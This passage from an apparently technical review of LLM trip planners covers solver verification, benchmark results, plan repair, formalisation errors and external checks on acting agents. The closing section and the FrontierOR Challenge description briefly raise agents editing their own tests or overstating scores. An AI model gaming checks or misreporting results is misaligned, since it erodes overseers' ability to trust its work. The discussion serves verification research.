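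Baek can't rule out that the models had seen some of these instances in training, but also tested the algorithms on new ones. The two algorithms that the paper examines in detail adapt ideas from earlier research and tune them well. None of the problems involves planning a route. The one algorithm Baek requested for all the queueing networks did much worse than separate algorithms for each type, so a single request for "a trip planner" may also be too broad.

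*FrontierOR* is a harder test because the model gets a prose description without the mathematics, and the problems are very large, typically with about 40,000 variables. The model's program succeeds on an instance if it finds a feasible answer within 1% of Gurobi's and takes no longer than Gurobi did. On the full set of 180 tasks, the strongest of twelve models, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 39% of the instances, or 60% without the speed condition.

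GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well on Baek's problems, succeeded on only 22%, and 34% of its answers were feasible. The two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the errors in *FrontierOR* suggest that formalisation is part of it. Across the twelve models, the most common faults were wrong or missing constraints and badly formatted input or output, while weak search methods accounted for only a small share.

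Feedback improved the programs substantially. The researchers had three systems revise the best model's programs for the 50 hardest tasks, with up to 20 candidates per task. Each system tested its candidates on one instance, where a checker reported any violated constraints. On instances held back for the final test, the best system raised the success rate from 51% to 78%, and the share of feasible answers from 65% to 96%. The other two systems reached 76%. Even with the best system, the success rate fell on seven of the tasks, so an improvement on one instance doesn't guarantee improvement on others.

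*FrontierOR* also found that stronger models more often wrote local search or mixed methods, while weaker ones mostly passed the whole problem to a solver. This seems to contradict the advice in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, but the problems differ. In *FrontierOR*, Gurobi failed to prove an optimum within an hour on about half of the large instances, so there was plenty of room for a good heuristic. An exact solver can often finish planning a single day of sightseeing, so the model should only state the problem in that case. For larger trips, a search algorithm written by a strong model is worth trying as the heuristic that runs alongside the solver.

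*The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) announces a competition for AI agents that design algorithms. It opens in January 2027 and will test agents directly on routing problems, with orienteering listed as one example. The organisers will run an independent checker on every solution and recalculate its score, so a program can't gain by overstating its score.

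## Correcting a plan while changing little of it

A solver that works only from the formal request can return a feasible plan that has nothing in common with the model's draft. That wastes whatever the draft got right about wishes nobody wrote down, and it is worse if the traveller has already accepted the draft and booked it. Repair looks for a feasible plan that resembles the old one. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* states the ideal as an optimisation problem:

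$$P^* \in \arg\min_{X \in \mathcal{F}} d(P, X)$$

Here $P$ is the old plan, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of feasible plans, and $d$ measures how much a plan differs from $P$. The idea is older than language models. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) mentions Kambhampati's 1990 work on minimal perturbation planning and a 2006 measure called plan stability.

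### What counts as a small change

Which plan is closest to M-T-G depends on the choice of $d$. The table compares four of the 14 feasible plans. The last column uses the checker's times for M-T-G as the old times, with the museum at 60, the tower at 205 and the garden at 305. Each visit kept in the plan moves as little as the day allows.

| Feasible plan | Score | Sights dropped or added | Positions changed | Minutes moved |
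|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-M-G | 120 | 0 | 2 | 260 |
| K-M-G | 115 | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| M-G | 90 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| T-G | 70 | 1 | 1 | 145 |

If only the selection of sights matters, T-M-G is closest to the original plan because it keeps all three visits and swaps only the first two. If each sight's position in the order also matters, T-M-G changes two positions, while M-G, which leaves out the tower, changes one. T-G also changes one, but M-G has the higher score. M-G is also closest when changes are measured in minutes, unless dropping a visit counts as more than 230 minutes of moved time.

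The right measure depends on what the traveller has already committed to. If she holds a museum ticket for ten o'clock, T-M-G is impossible and M-G is the best she can do. But T-M-G is plainly better if she has only just read the chatbot's suggestion and has no reason to keep its times.

A solver can handle all of these measures. With $Y_i$ equal to 1 for each sight in the new plan, the number of sights dropped or added is

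$$d = \sum_{i \in P} (1 - Y_i) + \sum_{i \notin P} Y_i$$

This is linear, so it fits into the models used to find the best plan. An SMT solver can first allow no changes, then one, then two, and so on. The first feasible plan it finds is provably one of the closest to the original.

A traveller may prefer a plan with more changes if it scores higher. Suppose the traveller has accepted T-M-G and the tower then closes for repairs. M-G is one change away and scores 90, while K-M-G is two changes away and scores 115. To weigh the score against the number of changes, the solver can maximise the score minus $\lambda d$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per change. It then chooses K-M-G, which adds the market, as long as $\lambda$ is below 25 points.

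### Google's trip planner

Zhai and Awasthi describe a planner of this kind, which Google had recently introduced in Search as of June 2025. A version of Gemini drafts the trip as a list of activities, each with a suggested duration and level of importance. The system adds current opening hours and travel times, and searches for related activities that could replace any that have to be dropped.

An optimisation program then works in two stages, starting with single days. For every set of activities up to a maximum size, it finds the best timetable and scores the set, mainly on how closely the set resembles the draft and whether the timetable works. A set that can't fit into the day scores zero. With 20 activities to choose from and at most five a day, there would be about 21,700 sets, few enough for a computer to score them all.

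The program saves time with dynamic programming, which builds the answer for a large set from the answers for smaller ones. In the four-sight day, the tower and the museum both fit only if the tower comes first, and the museum visit ends at 235 at the earliest. Once the program has worked this out, it can add the garden without recomputing the first two visits.

The second stage chooses a set $A_p$ for each day $p$ so that no activity appears on two days. If $q_p(A_p)$ is the score of that set, the problem is

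$$\max \sum_p q_p(A_p) \qquad \text{with } A_p \cap A_r = \emptyset \text{ for } p \ne r$$

This is a form of weighted set packing, the NP-hard problem of picking the most valuable sets from a collection without letting any two overlap. With 21,700 sets for each of three days, there are about ten trillion combinations, though many contain overlapping sets. The program therefore starts from the draft's division into days and exchanges activities between two days at a time, as long as the total score rises.

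Zhai and Awasthi illustrate this with a draft plan that schedules a science museum visit after closing time. The program moves the visit to an earlier hour on day 1. This leaves room on day 2 for a morning hike that was planned for day 3 but is closer to day 2's other activities.

Exchanging activities between two days can miss an improvement that involves three. If every day is full, the best change may be to move one activity from each day to the next, which no single exchange can do. This limitation matters less here than in ordinary route planning, because the corrected plan is meant to stay close to the draft.

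The New York and San Francisco examples test different parts of the system. In New York, famous museums got into the plan only when Zhai and Awasthi removed the model's draft, so the draft had kept them out. The San Francisco example compares the draft with the corrected plan. The model had already chosen good stops, including Coit Tower and the de Young museum, which has its own observation tower, and the program only had to regroup them.

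Staying close to a draft also preserves any misunderstanding of what the traveller wants. If Gemini had suggested the Guggenheim to the traveller who wanted to avoid crowds, the program would probably have kept it, provided it was open and easy to reach.

Zhai and Awasthi don't report how many drafts were infeasible, how many plans remained infeasible after correction, or how much of a typical draft survived. They also don't give the formula for similarity, so it isn't clear how the planner weighs dropping an activity against moving it to another day. The design is sensible, but readers outside Google can't tell from this how well it works.

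### ITINERA and ROAM

Other systems optimise the route before the model writes the itinerary. *ITINERA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) plans one-day city walks this way. A language model splits the request into separate likes and dislikes, and the system retrieves places that match. A program then groups places that all lie close together, keeps the groups that match best, and finds a short route through the groups and the places within them. GPT-4 then picks the stops from this ordered list. It must also ensure that the walk fits the available time and that bars come in the evening, so no solver guarantees either.

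Tang and colleagues tested the system on itineraries from a travel agency. These are the results for Shanghai:

| Itinerary | Share of the agency's places included | Extra distance per place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 18.4% | 258 m |
| The same, with the database of places | 34.2% | 240 m |
| ITINERA without route optimisation | 32.8% | 243 m |
| ITINERA | 31.4% | 86 m |
| The agency's own | – | 124 m |

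The extra distance is how much longer a route is than the shortest one through the same places. The database improved the choice of places, while the optimisation shortened the route but made the choice of places slightly worse. The agency's own walks contain longer detours than ITINERA's, so a good guide may not aim for the shortest route.

People preferred the system too. When 464 users rated how well the itineraries matched the request, they gave the system's an average of 3.5 and GPT-4's 2.6, while 33 travel assistants gave them 3.6 and 2.9. But GPT-4 was again working without the database, so we can't tell from these ratings how much the optimisation contributed. The models are also long out of date.

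The ROAM system of Ye and Lin (2026) extends the approach to several days and treats closing times as binding. It also groups nearby places and finds a route for each day. It then repairs the timetable before passing it to the language model, which mostly has to write up a finished plan. Without the repair step, about 30% of visits began after closing time.

When a visit comes too late, the program tries swapping it with each later visit and accepts a swap that reduces the number of violations. After at most ten rounds, it drops whatever it couldn't fix.

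On M-T-G, this rule would fail to find the best plan. The tower visit is late, and the only later visit is the garden. Swapping the two gives M-G-T, which makes the tower visit even later, so the program would then drop the tower and return M-G. To reach T-M-G, it would have to swap the tower with an earlier visit. A rule that tried swaps in both directions would find T-M-G immediately, with very little extra computation.

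ROAM's bonus for well-rated places also has little effect on which route it chooses. When the program looks for the shortest route, it subtracts a bonus from the distance to each place, with higher-rated places getting a larger bonus. But every route through the day's group enters each place exactly once, so the same total is subtracted from every route and the shortest one stays the shortest. The bonus can change the choice only when short journeys reach a lower limit on the reduced distances. This probably explains why the measured results hardly changed when Ye and Lin removed the bonus, although they thought the plans looked worse.

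Qi and colleagues' *Embark Now* points out that dividing a city into areas in advance can overfill one day, because the places a traveller most wants to see may all lie in the same area. Its planner can therefore replace a minor stop with one of the same type from another area, if the traveller asked for it or if the change saves enough time. In Tianjin, grouping stops by area shortened the routes by 12.5% but slightly lowered the total score. With replacements as well, the routes were 19% shorter and the score recovered.

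### Revising a trip after a cancellation

In the work described so far, the plan being corrected is a draft. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (September 2026) compares three ways to revise an itinerary that the traveller has already accepted.

- Replanning starts from the request again, with a language model to read it and the fixed Z3 program to find any feasible plan.
- Hierarchical repair uses a program called IPyHOPPER and no language model. It arranges the old plan as a tree of tasks and subtasks, finds the action that no longer works, and redoes the small task that contains it. If that fails, it redoes the larger task above.
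- In local editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items and leaves the rest alone. It gets one more round than there are cancellations.

The test cases come from TREK. In 500 of them, one flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. A feasible revision exists for 375 of these. For the other 125, the right answer is to refuse, because the traveller had insisted on the hotel that became unavailable. In another 200 cases, all solvable, two or three bookings fail at once. "Kept" is the share of the accepted plan that survives, averaged over successful revisions.

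| Method | Model | One cancellation: success | Kept | Two or three: success | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning with Z3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 65% | 85.5% | 57% |
| | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 65% | 84.0% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | none | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |
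| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 92% | 75.5% | 87% |
| | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 92% | 67.0% | 86% |

With one cancellation, the best replanner succeeded in 485 cases and hierarchical repair in 484, but repair changed much less of the plan. The shares kept could mislead if the two methods had succeeded on different trips, so the researchers also compared them on the 346 trips that both revised successfully. On those trips, replanning made 6.8 changes on average and kept 65% of the plan, while repair made 1.0 and kept 93%.

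The overall success rates combine two abilities, fixing solvable trips and detecting impossible ones. With DeepSeek, replanning fixed 338 of the solvable trips and local editing fixed 318. But replanning detected only 85 of the 125 impossible trips, while local editing detected them all and so had the higher overall success rate. Detecting an impossible trip here meant finding one particular kind of conflict, which is much easier than proving that no plan exists.

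### How small the repairs were

The researchers caution that they haven't shown any of the methods to find the smallest possible change. Their figures allow a stronger conclusion about the successful repairs, at least by their own way of counting. A cancelled booking has to go, so each cancellation requires at least one change. Hierarchical repair succeeded on 137 trips with two cancellations and 41 with three, which makes a minimum average of

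$$\frac{137 \cdot 2 + 41 \cdot 3}{178} = 2.230$$

The reported average is also 2.230. The same calculation gives the reported averages for local editing with all three models. So every successful repair of these trips, by either method, changed exactly one counted item per cancellation.

That count compares the set of attractions on each day and ignores their order and times, so reordering M-T-G as T-M-G would count as no change. It also counts dropping an attraction as one change, the same as replacing it. If the tower closed, M-G and K-M-G would therefore be equally close to T-M-G, although K-M-G is worth 25 points more.

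So neither method ever succeeded by changing a booking that was still available. Some of the failed trips may have needed such a change, for example because the only replacement flight made a hotel in another city unusable. Replanning can change anything, which may be why it did better with several cancellations.

### Costs, timeouts and limits

The methods also use different numbers of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The ranges cover the three models.

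| Method | Tokens per trip, one cancellation | Two or three | Median time, one cancellation | Two or three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning with Z3 | 938–1,369 | 1,086–1,594 | 2.0–3.9 s | 2.6–4.5 s |
| Hierarchical repair | 0 | 0 | 2.0 s | 2.3 s |
| Local editing | 19,486–24,205 | 34,843–67,631 | 8.3–17.2 s | 12.3–30.8 s |

Local editing used by far the most text, although its successful revisions were about as small as those of hierarchical repair. Hierarchical repair was usually quick, but with several cancellations it reached its 300-second limit on 12 of the 200 trips. Those 12 trips account for more than half of its 22 failures and raise its average time from about two seconds to 20.

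Local editing adapts a method from *iTIMO* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which changed one stop in real itineraries and asked models to reverse the change. On trips in Melbourne, DeepSeek's reasoning model restored the original 59% of the time when it had to delete a stop, 35% when it had to replace one and 28% when it had to add one. Deletion leaves far fewer options, so a random guess would be right about 18% of the time, compared with about 4% for the other two edits. The data contain no times, so the original test doesn't show whether models can edit a plan without breaking its timetable.

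The researchers give several reasons why their results don't settle which of the three approaches is best. The methods differ in how much of the plan they reopen, but also in the feedback they get, the options they may consider and the time they have. The cancellations are artificial and all arrive at once, before the trip begins. The trips with three cancellations are also different from those with two, so the extra cancellation may not fully explain why local editing with Gemini succeeded in 46 of 50 cases with flight and hotel cancellations but only 19 of 50 with all three. The researchers also had to rerun several hundred local-editing cases after technical errors, and some records for Qwen are missing.

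Another reason for caution about the 65% is that nothing in the Z3 program required it to keep any of the original plan, so the figure measures how much survives by accident. With a limit on the number of changes, the same solver could search for the closest plan and prove that no closer one exists. None of the three methods did this, so the comparison leaves out the approach that follows most directly from the definition of repair.

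### When to replan, repair or edit

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a rule for the choice. Repair is better than replanning when

$$\Delta + c_R + \sigma D_R \le c_P + \sigma D_P$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one, $c_R$ and $c_P$ are the effort of computing the two plans, $D_R$ and $D_P$ are the numbers of changes they make, and $\sigma$ is how much each change inconveniences the people who rely on the plan. If neither plan is worthwhile, it is better to give up the goal.

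On the 346 trips that both methods revised, replanning made an average of 5.8 more changes than repair. If the new plan was worth €58 more to the traveller and the cost of computing either plan was negligible, repair would be the better choice once each change cost her more than €10. Changing a non-refundable hotel booking easily costs that much. For a draft she hasn't booked or shown to anyone, $\sigma$ is close to zero and there is little reason to protect it.

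Tewari expects repair to get worse as damage spreads through the plan. If 12 visits form a single chain in which each depends on the one before, a problem with a randomly chosen visit means rechecking 6.5 visits on average. If the same visits form four independent days of three, the average is two. Tewari checked this theoretical rule for mathematical errors but didn't fit it to any data, and in practice $\Delta$ is hard to know without computing both plans.

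The results in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with the idea that damage can spread through a plan. Their planner keeps every earlier decision whose inputs haven't changed. After an attraction closed, it kept 81% of the itinerary, compared with 35% when it planned from scratch. After a budget cut, the two approaches gave identical plans. A closed attraction affects one slot in one day, but the flights, hotel and activities share a budget, so a cut that affects the plan reopens all of those decisions.

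For booked trips, the September comparison supports trying repair first and replanning only if repair fails. Of the 200 trips with several cancellations, hierarchical repair succeeded on 178 and replanning with Gemini on 186. Both methods succeeded on only 167, so at least one succeeded on 197. Of the 375 solvable trips with one cancellation, at least one method succeeded on 373. Nobody has tested this combination, and it needs a checker that can detect when a repair has failed. A time limit well under 300 seconds would make sense, since most repairs take about two seconds.

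Local editing is harder to recommend than hierarchical repair for cancellations, because it succeeded less often, cost more and kept no more of the plan. It is better suited to requests that a task tree can't represent, such as replacing the second museum with somewhere quieter. The edited plan should then go through the checker like any other.

If repair and replanning both fail, a solver may be able to prove that no plan exists, and then the request has to change. Dev and colleagues' system searches separately for the smallest increase in budget, the fewest days to cut and the nearest month that would make the trip possible. It runs the whole planner on each candidate, so every option the traveller sees comes with a plan. When the budget was 5% below the minimum for the trip, 56% of the answers offered all three kinds of change.

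## Finding errors in the formal version of the request

Solvers, certificates and repair programs all depend on the formal version of the request being correct, so if it leaves out a constraint, an unworkable plan can still have a valid certificate.

Suppose the traveller with the four-sight day insists on the market, and the model that writes the constraints leaves out its closing time. The best score is then 115, and two plans reach it. One is K-M-G, which works. The other is M-K-G:

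| Stop | Arrival | Start | Leaves | Latest time in the formal version | Real latest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 20 | 60 | 180 | 240 | 240 |
| Market | 195 | 195 | 255 | none | 180 |
| Garden | 275 | 275 | 335 | 300 | 300 |
| Hotel | 360 | – | – | 360 | 360 |

She would reach the market at 12:15, 15 minutes after its last start time. The formal version doesn't favour K-M-G, and a solver that breaks ties by travel time would choose M-K-G, which has 80 minutes of travel instead of 85.

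A checker catches the mistake if it looks up the market's hours in its own records, but not if it tests the plan against the same faulty constraints. The score doesn't reveal the mistake either, because 115 is also the best score for the correct version. This is a common problem with judging a formal version by its best value. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, planted single errors in correct formulations of short word problems. The best value stayed the same in 23.8% of the cases they analysed for this effect.

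Errors that produce no error message are also very common on hard problems. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a test on problems with several interacting parts, in which DeepSeek-V3.2's programs led to a feasible answer 91.1% of the time but stated the problem correctly only 0.5% of the time. Sending the solver's error messages back to the model helps only with coding errors, which make up 21% to 31% of failures. *NLData2Opt* (October 2026) still found that models' programs ran more often than they gave the right value.

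### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example from the four-sight day | How it shows | What finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | "The museum, the tower and the garden" becomes a fixed order | The solver reports that no plan exists | Reading the constraints back to her |
| Omitted constraint | The market has no closing time | She arrives after it has closed | A test plan that breaks only that rule |
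| Wrong data | The program looks for the scores under the wrong name | Staying at the hotel is "optimal", with zero points | Comparing every number with its source |
| Badly chosen objective | The program minimises travel time | She visits only the market | Showing her the plan next to a fuller one |
| Unstated need | She can't manage the tower's stairs | Every check passes | Asking her |

The first example resembles a real case in *LLMAP*, the route-planning paper that reported trouble with an SMT solver. A small model read "I want to go to the supermarket and the library today" as a rule about which to visit first.

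An error can also make the formal version too strict or too loose. Wang and colleagues explain in their study of model-written solvers that if the version is only too strict, any plan it produces will still work, though it may rule out the best plan or every plan. A version that is too loose can produce plans that break the real rules, but a good checker will reject them. If the solver wrongly reports that a trip is impossible, however, there is no plan to check. A simple precaution is to run the language model's own draft through the checker, since one workable plan proves that the trip is possible.

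Omissions make up a large share of the errors. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) attributes 37.3% of errors on one set of word problems and 20.0% on a harder set to missing constraints. Omissions are a particular danger in trip planning because travellers seldom mention rules they assume everyone knows, such as that a market closes at some point.

### Programs that find no data

In *Graph-Grounded Optimization*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested models that saw only a description of the problem, while the numbers were in a data file. Their seven problems included choosing sites for clinical trials and routing people away from a wildfire. Each model had to write a program that read the file and called a solver. The prompt didn't include the file's field names or a sample of its data.

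| Model | Exactly right | The other answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 7 | One omitted a penalty, one was wrongly "impossible", one was off by a factor of about 100 |
| o3 | 2 of 7 | Two trivial answers of zero, one wrongly "impossible", two crashes |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 of 7 | Three trivial answers of zero, one omitted a penalty, one crash |
| OptiMind, trained for formalisation | 1 of 7 | Two trivial answers of zero, one wrongly "impossible", three crashes |
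| Phi-4 | 0 of 7 | Three trivial answers of zero, four crashes |

The answers of zero are the most worrying, because the solver reported them as optimal. In one problem, GPT-4.1's program looked for a list called "drugs", but the file called it "candidates". The program found nothing, went through an empty list and returned a best value of zero. GPT-4.1 was exactly right only on the two problems whose descriptions happened to use the same names as the file.

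The test was harsh because it didn't show the models the file's structure, as a sensible planner would. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru agree that a sample of the data would help, and they are promoting a database system that supplies such information. But when they gave OptiMind the field names, none of its programs was exactly right and six of the seven crashed, mostly because of coding mistakes. Seven problems provide only weak evidence for ranking the models, and newer models probably do better.

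Two simple precautions would have caught the zeros. The program can stop when a field is missing instead of continuing with an empty list. It can also reject a plan that scores no points whenever visiting even one sight is feasible.

Data can also be missing even when the program reads the right field. In one of the seven problems, choosing countries for health funding, the formula gave a bonus for covering several regions. Many countries had no region in the data, so the bonus was the same for every choice. If the market's record has a blank closing time and the program treats a blank as "always open", M-K-G becomes feasible again. Counting the blanks in each field before solving can reveal these gaps.

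### Errands that the solver skipped

*LLMAP* shows that a badly chosen objective can lead to poor routes even when the request has been understood correctly. It tested 1,000 requests in 27 cities, in which a student travels from an airport to a university campus and wants to run errands on the way, such as going to a pharmacy or a bank. The SMT solver received the correct time limits, opening hours and rules about order, but its routes included only 13.9% of the errands because the formal version did not reward stops.

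*LLMAP*'s own search program, given the same correct information, included 96.7% of the errands and broke no rules. It first includes as many errands as possible, then weighs the quality of the places against the distance.

When the researchers made every errand compulsory for the SMT solver, its routes included all of them but broke the rules about order in 60.4% of cases and opening hours in 22.4%. Some of these trips were probably impossible with every errand included, and the solver would have reported that if the formal version had been correct. The original version also produced routes that broke opening hours in 11.1% of cases, so its objective wasn't its only fault. The results are therefore better evidence about these two formulations than about SMT solvers in general.

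### Turning tastes into numbers

Preferences are harder to translate than deadlines. In *LLMAP*, a language model also estimates how much the user cares about short distances compared with good places. GPT-4o identified nearly all the errands and rules about order, but its estimates of this balance were less accurate. The models in general could distinguish low, medium and high preferences, but not much finer differences.

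That can be too coarse to choose the right plan. If the traveller hasn't insisted on the market and each minute of travel costs $w$ points, K-M-G beats T-M-G when

$$115 - 85w > 120 - 110w, \quad\text{that is, when } w > 0.2$$

"I'd rather not spend too long on buses" doesn't settle whether $w$ is 0.15 or 0.25.

Shao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Travel Solver*, infer preferences from the traveller's old reviews. A language model lists what the person liked and disliked, drops passing matters such as the weather, and keeps the five most frequent items of each kind. Each attraction then gets

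$$10 \times (\text{liked features present}) + 20 \times (\text{disliked features absent})$$

A mixed-integer program chooses the trip. It met every stated constraint in 96.6% of 1,000 test requests, while GPT-4o alone managed 0.4%.

The formula gives an attraction with no known features a score of 100, because all five disliked features are absent. An attraction with two liked features and one disliked feature gets the same score, so the system can favour places it knows nothing about. Attractions cost nothing in the model, so the solver never has to trade points against money, even though the objective adds the two together and counts a point as a dollar. It takes the cheapest suitable flights, hotel and restaurants from its shortlist and separately picks the attractions with the most points.

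The evidence that travellers would like the results is thin. Another language model judged which plans suited the user better, based on a profile drawn from the same likes and dislikes. That tests whether the plan fits the profile, but the profile could be wrong. The data came from 1,155 of the most active reviewers, and most travellers have written far less. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) also infers preferences from past behaviour, so the user doesn't have to state them. It uses an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

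In *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 suggests sights, and the traveller picks some and describes the kind of trip she wants. GPT-4 then gives each sight a score from 0 to 10 and a visiting time, and a solver finds the best route within her time limit. If she doesn't like the result, she can change her description or her list and run the solver again.

Twelve people used *LAPPI* to plan trips to cities they had never visited, and also planned a trip with Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT. They found planning easier with *LAPPI* and were more confident in their plans. They didn't rate the final plans as significantly better at reflecting their preferences, but a study of twelve people could have detected only a large difference. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because all of *LAPPI*'s plans kept to the time limit, while four of the twelve made with the other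 tools ran over.

*LAPPI* can't add opening hours on request, because its formal problem can't represent them. On the four-sight day, this could lead to a plan that doesn't work. When opening hours are left out, four orders of the tower, museum and garden tie at 120 points and 110 minutes of travel, but only T-M-G fits the opening hours. Adjusting the scores would never reveal this. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the extra constraints when a user asks for something like an early lunch, though that would bring back the risk of formalisation errors.

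### Reading the constraints back

The planner can translate the constraints into plain words for the traveller to confirm. This takes one more model call and a minute of her time. It should work well for simple misreadings, such as "You must visit the museum before the tower."

People are not reliable at checking complicated rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of rules would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time. Plain English gave no significant advantage over formulas. Participants tended to approve the rules, so they did worst on the faulty ones, and they were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Travellers would probably do better with the rules for a day trip, which are much easier to follow, but a tendency to approve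 is still a serious weakness when the safeguard depends on someone objecting.

A missing rule is especially hard to spot in a list of correct ones. A table with a row for each sight would help, because "Market, last entry: none" stands out. Showing the finished plan with its times would help too, since a traveller who knows the town may notice that 12:15 is too late for the market.

A program can do some of this work. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tests a round trip on 64 safety requirements for kidney dialysis. A model turns the requirements into formulas, then back into words, then into formulas again, and a solver checks whether the two sets of formulas are equivalent. This equivalence test detected 62 of 64 deliberately altered values. But if the first translation had left out the market's closing time, the words and the second set of formulas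 would lack it too, and the two sets would still be equivalent. Finding the omission requires comparing the words with the original request and the market's records.

### Two independent formalisations

Two models can also formalise the same request separately. If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are the two versions, an SMT solver looks for a plan that satisfies exactly one of them:

$$(\varphi \land \neg\psi) \lor (\neg\varphi \land \psi)$$

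The two versions are equivalent if no plan satisfies one and violates the other. If such a plan exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), every comparison of this kind took less than a second. Both versions have to use the same variables, so someone must define a shared vocabulary first.

If only one version includes the market's closing time, the solver might return M-K-G. The planner can then ask whether a market visit may start at 12:15. That question is much easier to answer than whether a page of constraints is right. Comparing only the best scores would not reveal the difference, because both versions have a best score of 115.

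The method fails when both models make the same mistake. If each model independently omitted the closing time in 10% of cases, both would omit it in 1%. But if the request doesn't mention the market's hours, both may well leave them out. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese reasoning problems, used two independent translations, several audits and human reviewers, and still warns that shared misinterpretations may remain.

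An alternative that takes fewer resources is to have a second model judge the first one's work. In a small test by Li and Hai, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 91.7% of planted errors but also rejected 20.0% of correct formulations. When the test took a vote among five answers, the model found 93.2% of the errors and rejected 11.7% of the correct formulations. That is accurate enough to decide which formulations to check more closely, but automatically revising every rejected one would introduce errors into some that were correct.

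### Plans with known verdicts

Testing the formal version on plans whose verdicts are already known is the most direct way to find a missing rule. The solver fixes the visits and times of a test plan and reports whether it satisfies the constraints. For the traveller who insists on the market, four plans already cover a good deal:

| Test plan | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict means |
|---|---|---|
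| K-M-G | Accept | Some constraint is too strict |
| M-K-G | Reject | The market's closing time is missing |
| T-M-G | Reject | The market isn't compulsory |
| K-M-G with the garden at 14:00 | Reject | The return deadline is missing |

Each of the three bad plans breaks exactly one rule, so a wrong verdict on one of them shows which rule to check. Li and Hai mention an earlier system, VRPCoder, that tests delivery-routing programs this way. The tests take almost no computing time, but somebody has to know the right verdicts. A person who has forgotten that the market closes would also expect M-K-G to pass. The method therefore works best for rules that apply to every trip, such as opening hours, because a developer can write those tests once and reuse them.

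*VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) generates test cases automatically. For each constraint, the solver produces cases just inside the limit, exactly on it and just beyond it. A language model then judges each case from the original request, without seeing the formulas. The system also gives the model most of the solver's answer and asks it to work out the rest. With GPT-4o, 65.5% of the final answers were right on average. Among those that passed every test, 91.5% were right, but only about a third of the right answers passed every test, so a failed test is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The limit tests are based on constraints already in the program, so an omitted closing time would get no test of its own.

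Li and Hai change the numbers and check whether the result changes as it should. In the market example, one could set the latest start of the visit to minute 10. The traveller can't get there before minute 15, so a correct formal version would have no valid plan. If the solver still finds one, the closing time isn't restricting the plan.

Their tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct formulations, while an earlier method that looked for a large enough change in the result wrongly flagged 54.9% of them. The tests caught all 270 omissions for which a test of this kind was available, and 42.9% of all omissions. But these results relied on a reference listing the constraints each problem should contain, and without it the tests caught no omissions. An audit took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per problem, though each run could take minutes for a long trip.

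Avoiding false alarms also depends on reading the request correctly. When a language model read the request, the tests flagged 155 of 562 formulations that had given the right value, and about three-quarters of those flags came from misreadings.

### Asking the traveller

There are some questions only the traveller can answer, but each one tries her patience. The planner can ask fewer by solving the problem under each possible answer and asking only if the plan would change. If she insists on the market, K-M-G is the best plan whether the tower is worth 24 points or 30, so the planner doesn't need to ask about the tower's value. If she doesn't, that value determines whether K-M-G or T-M-G is better, and it is easier for her to choose between those two plans than to put a number on the tower.

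She shouldn't have to answer questions whose answers can be looked up in a record, such as when the market closes. She may not know, and a confident wrong answer would do as much harm as a missing constraint.

Unstated needs are the hardest to catch because they appear in neither the request nor the formal version, so comparing the two doesn't reveal them. Language models can guess some of these needs, but even GPT-5.6 often missed some in TREK. Asking travellers a few standard questions about stairs, food and travelling with children would catch many of the common ones, provided the formal version can represent the answers.

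## Applying external checks to agents that act

A bad itinerary does no harm until somebody follows it. But an agent is a program in which a language model carries out the steps itself, using tools such as a booking system, a code editor or a payment service. If an agent buys the museum ticket for M-T-G before anything has checked the plan, the traveller has paid for the first stop of a day that can't work. The check therefore has to come before the action, which is easier in some kinds of work than in others.

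### How other tasks differ from trips

Five things made trips easy to check. Somebody could write the constraints down, the records were mostly reliable, a check took a single pass, the whole plan existed before anyone acted on it, and the language model had no way to change the checker. Other work meets these conditions to varying degrees:

| Condition | Airline booking | Software changes | Office work |
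|---|---|---|---|
| Written constraints | Fare and cancellation rules | Tests and file permissions, but seldom everything the change should do | Spending limits and approvals, but little about tact or judgement |
| Reliable data | The reservation database | The files themselves | Messages and documents, some of them from strangers |
| Cheap checking | Yes | Yes for a single command, less so for a full set of tests | Yes for a payment, no for a letter |
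| Complete plan before action | Sometimes, though the customer may change it | Yes for a finished change, no for commands run along the way | Rarely |
| Checker out of reach | Yes, if the airline runs it | Only if the agent can't edit the tests or settings | Depends on the agent's permissions |

Booking is the agent task closest to trip planning. In τ²-bench, a widely used test, a model works as a customer service agent for an airline, with the airline's rules in its prompt. The booking tools accept any well-formed request, even one the rules forbid. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on these tasks left the database in a wrong state without any error message. A short program can decide from the records whether a customer may cancel, because the answer depends on the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already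 taken.

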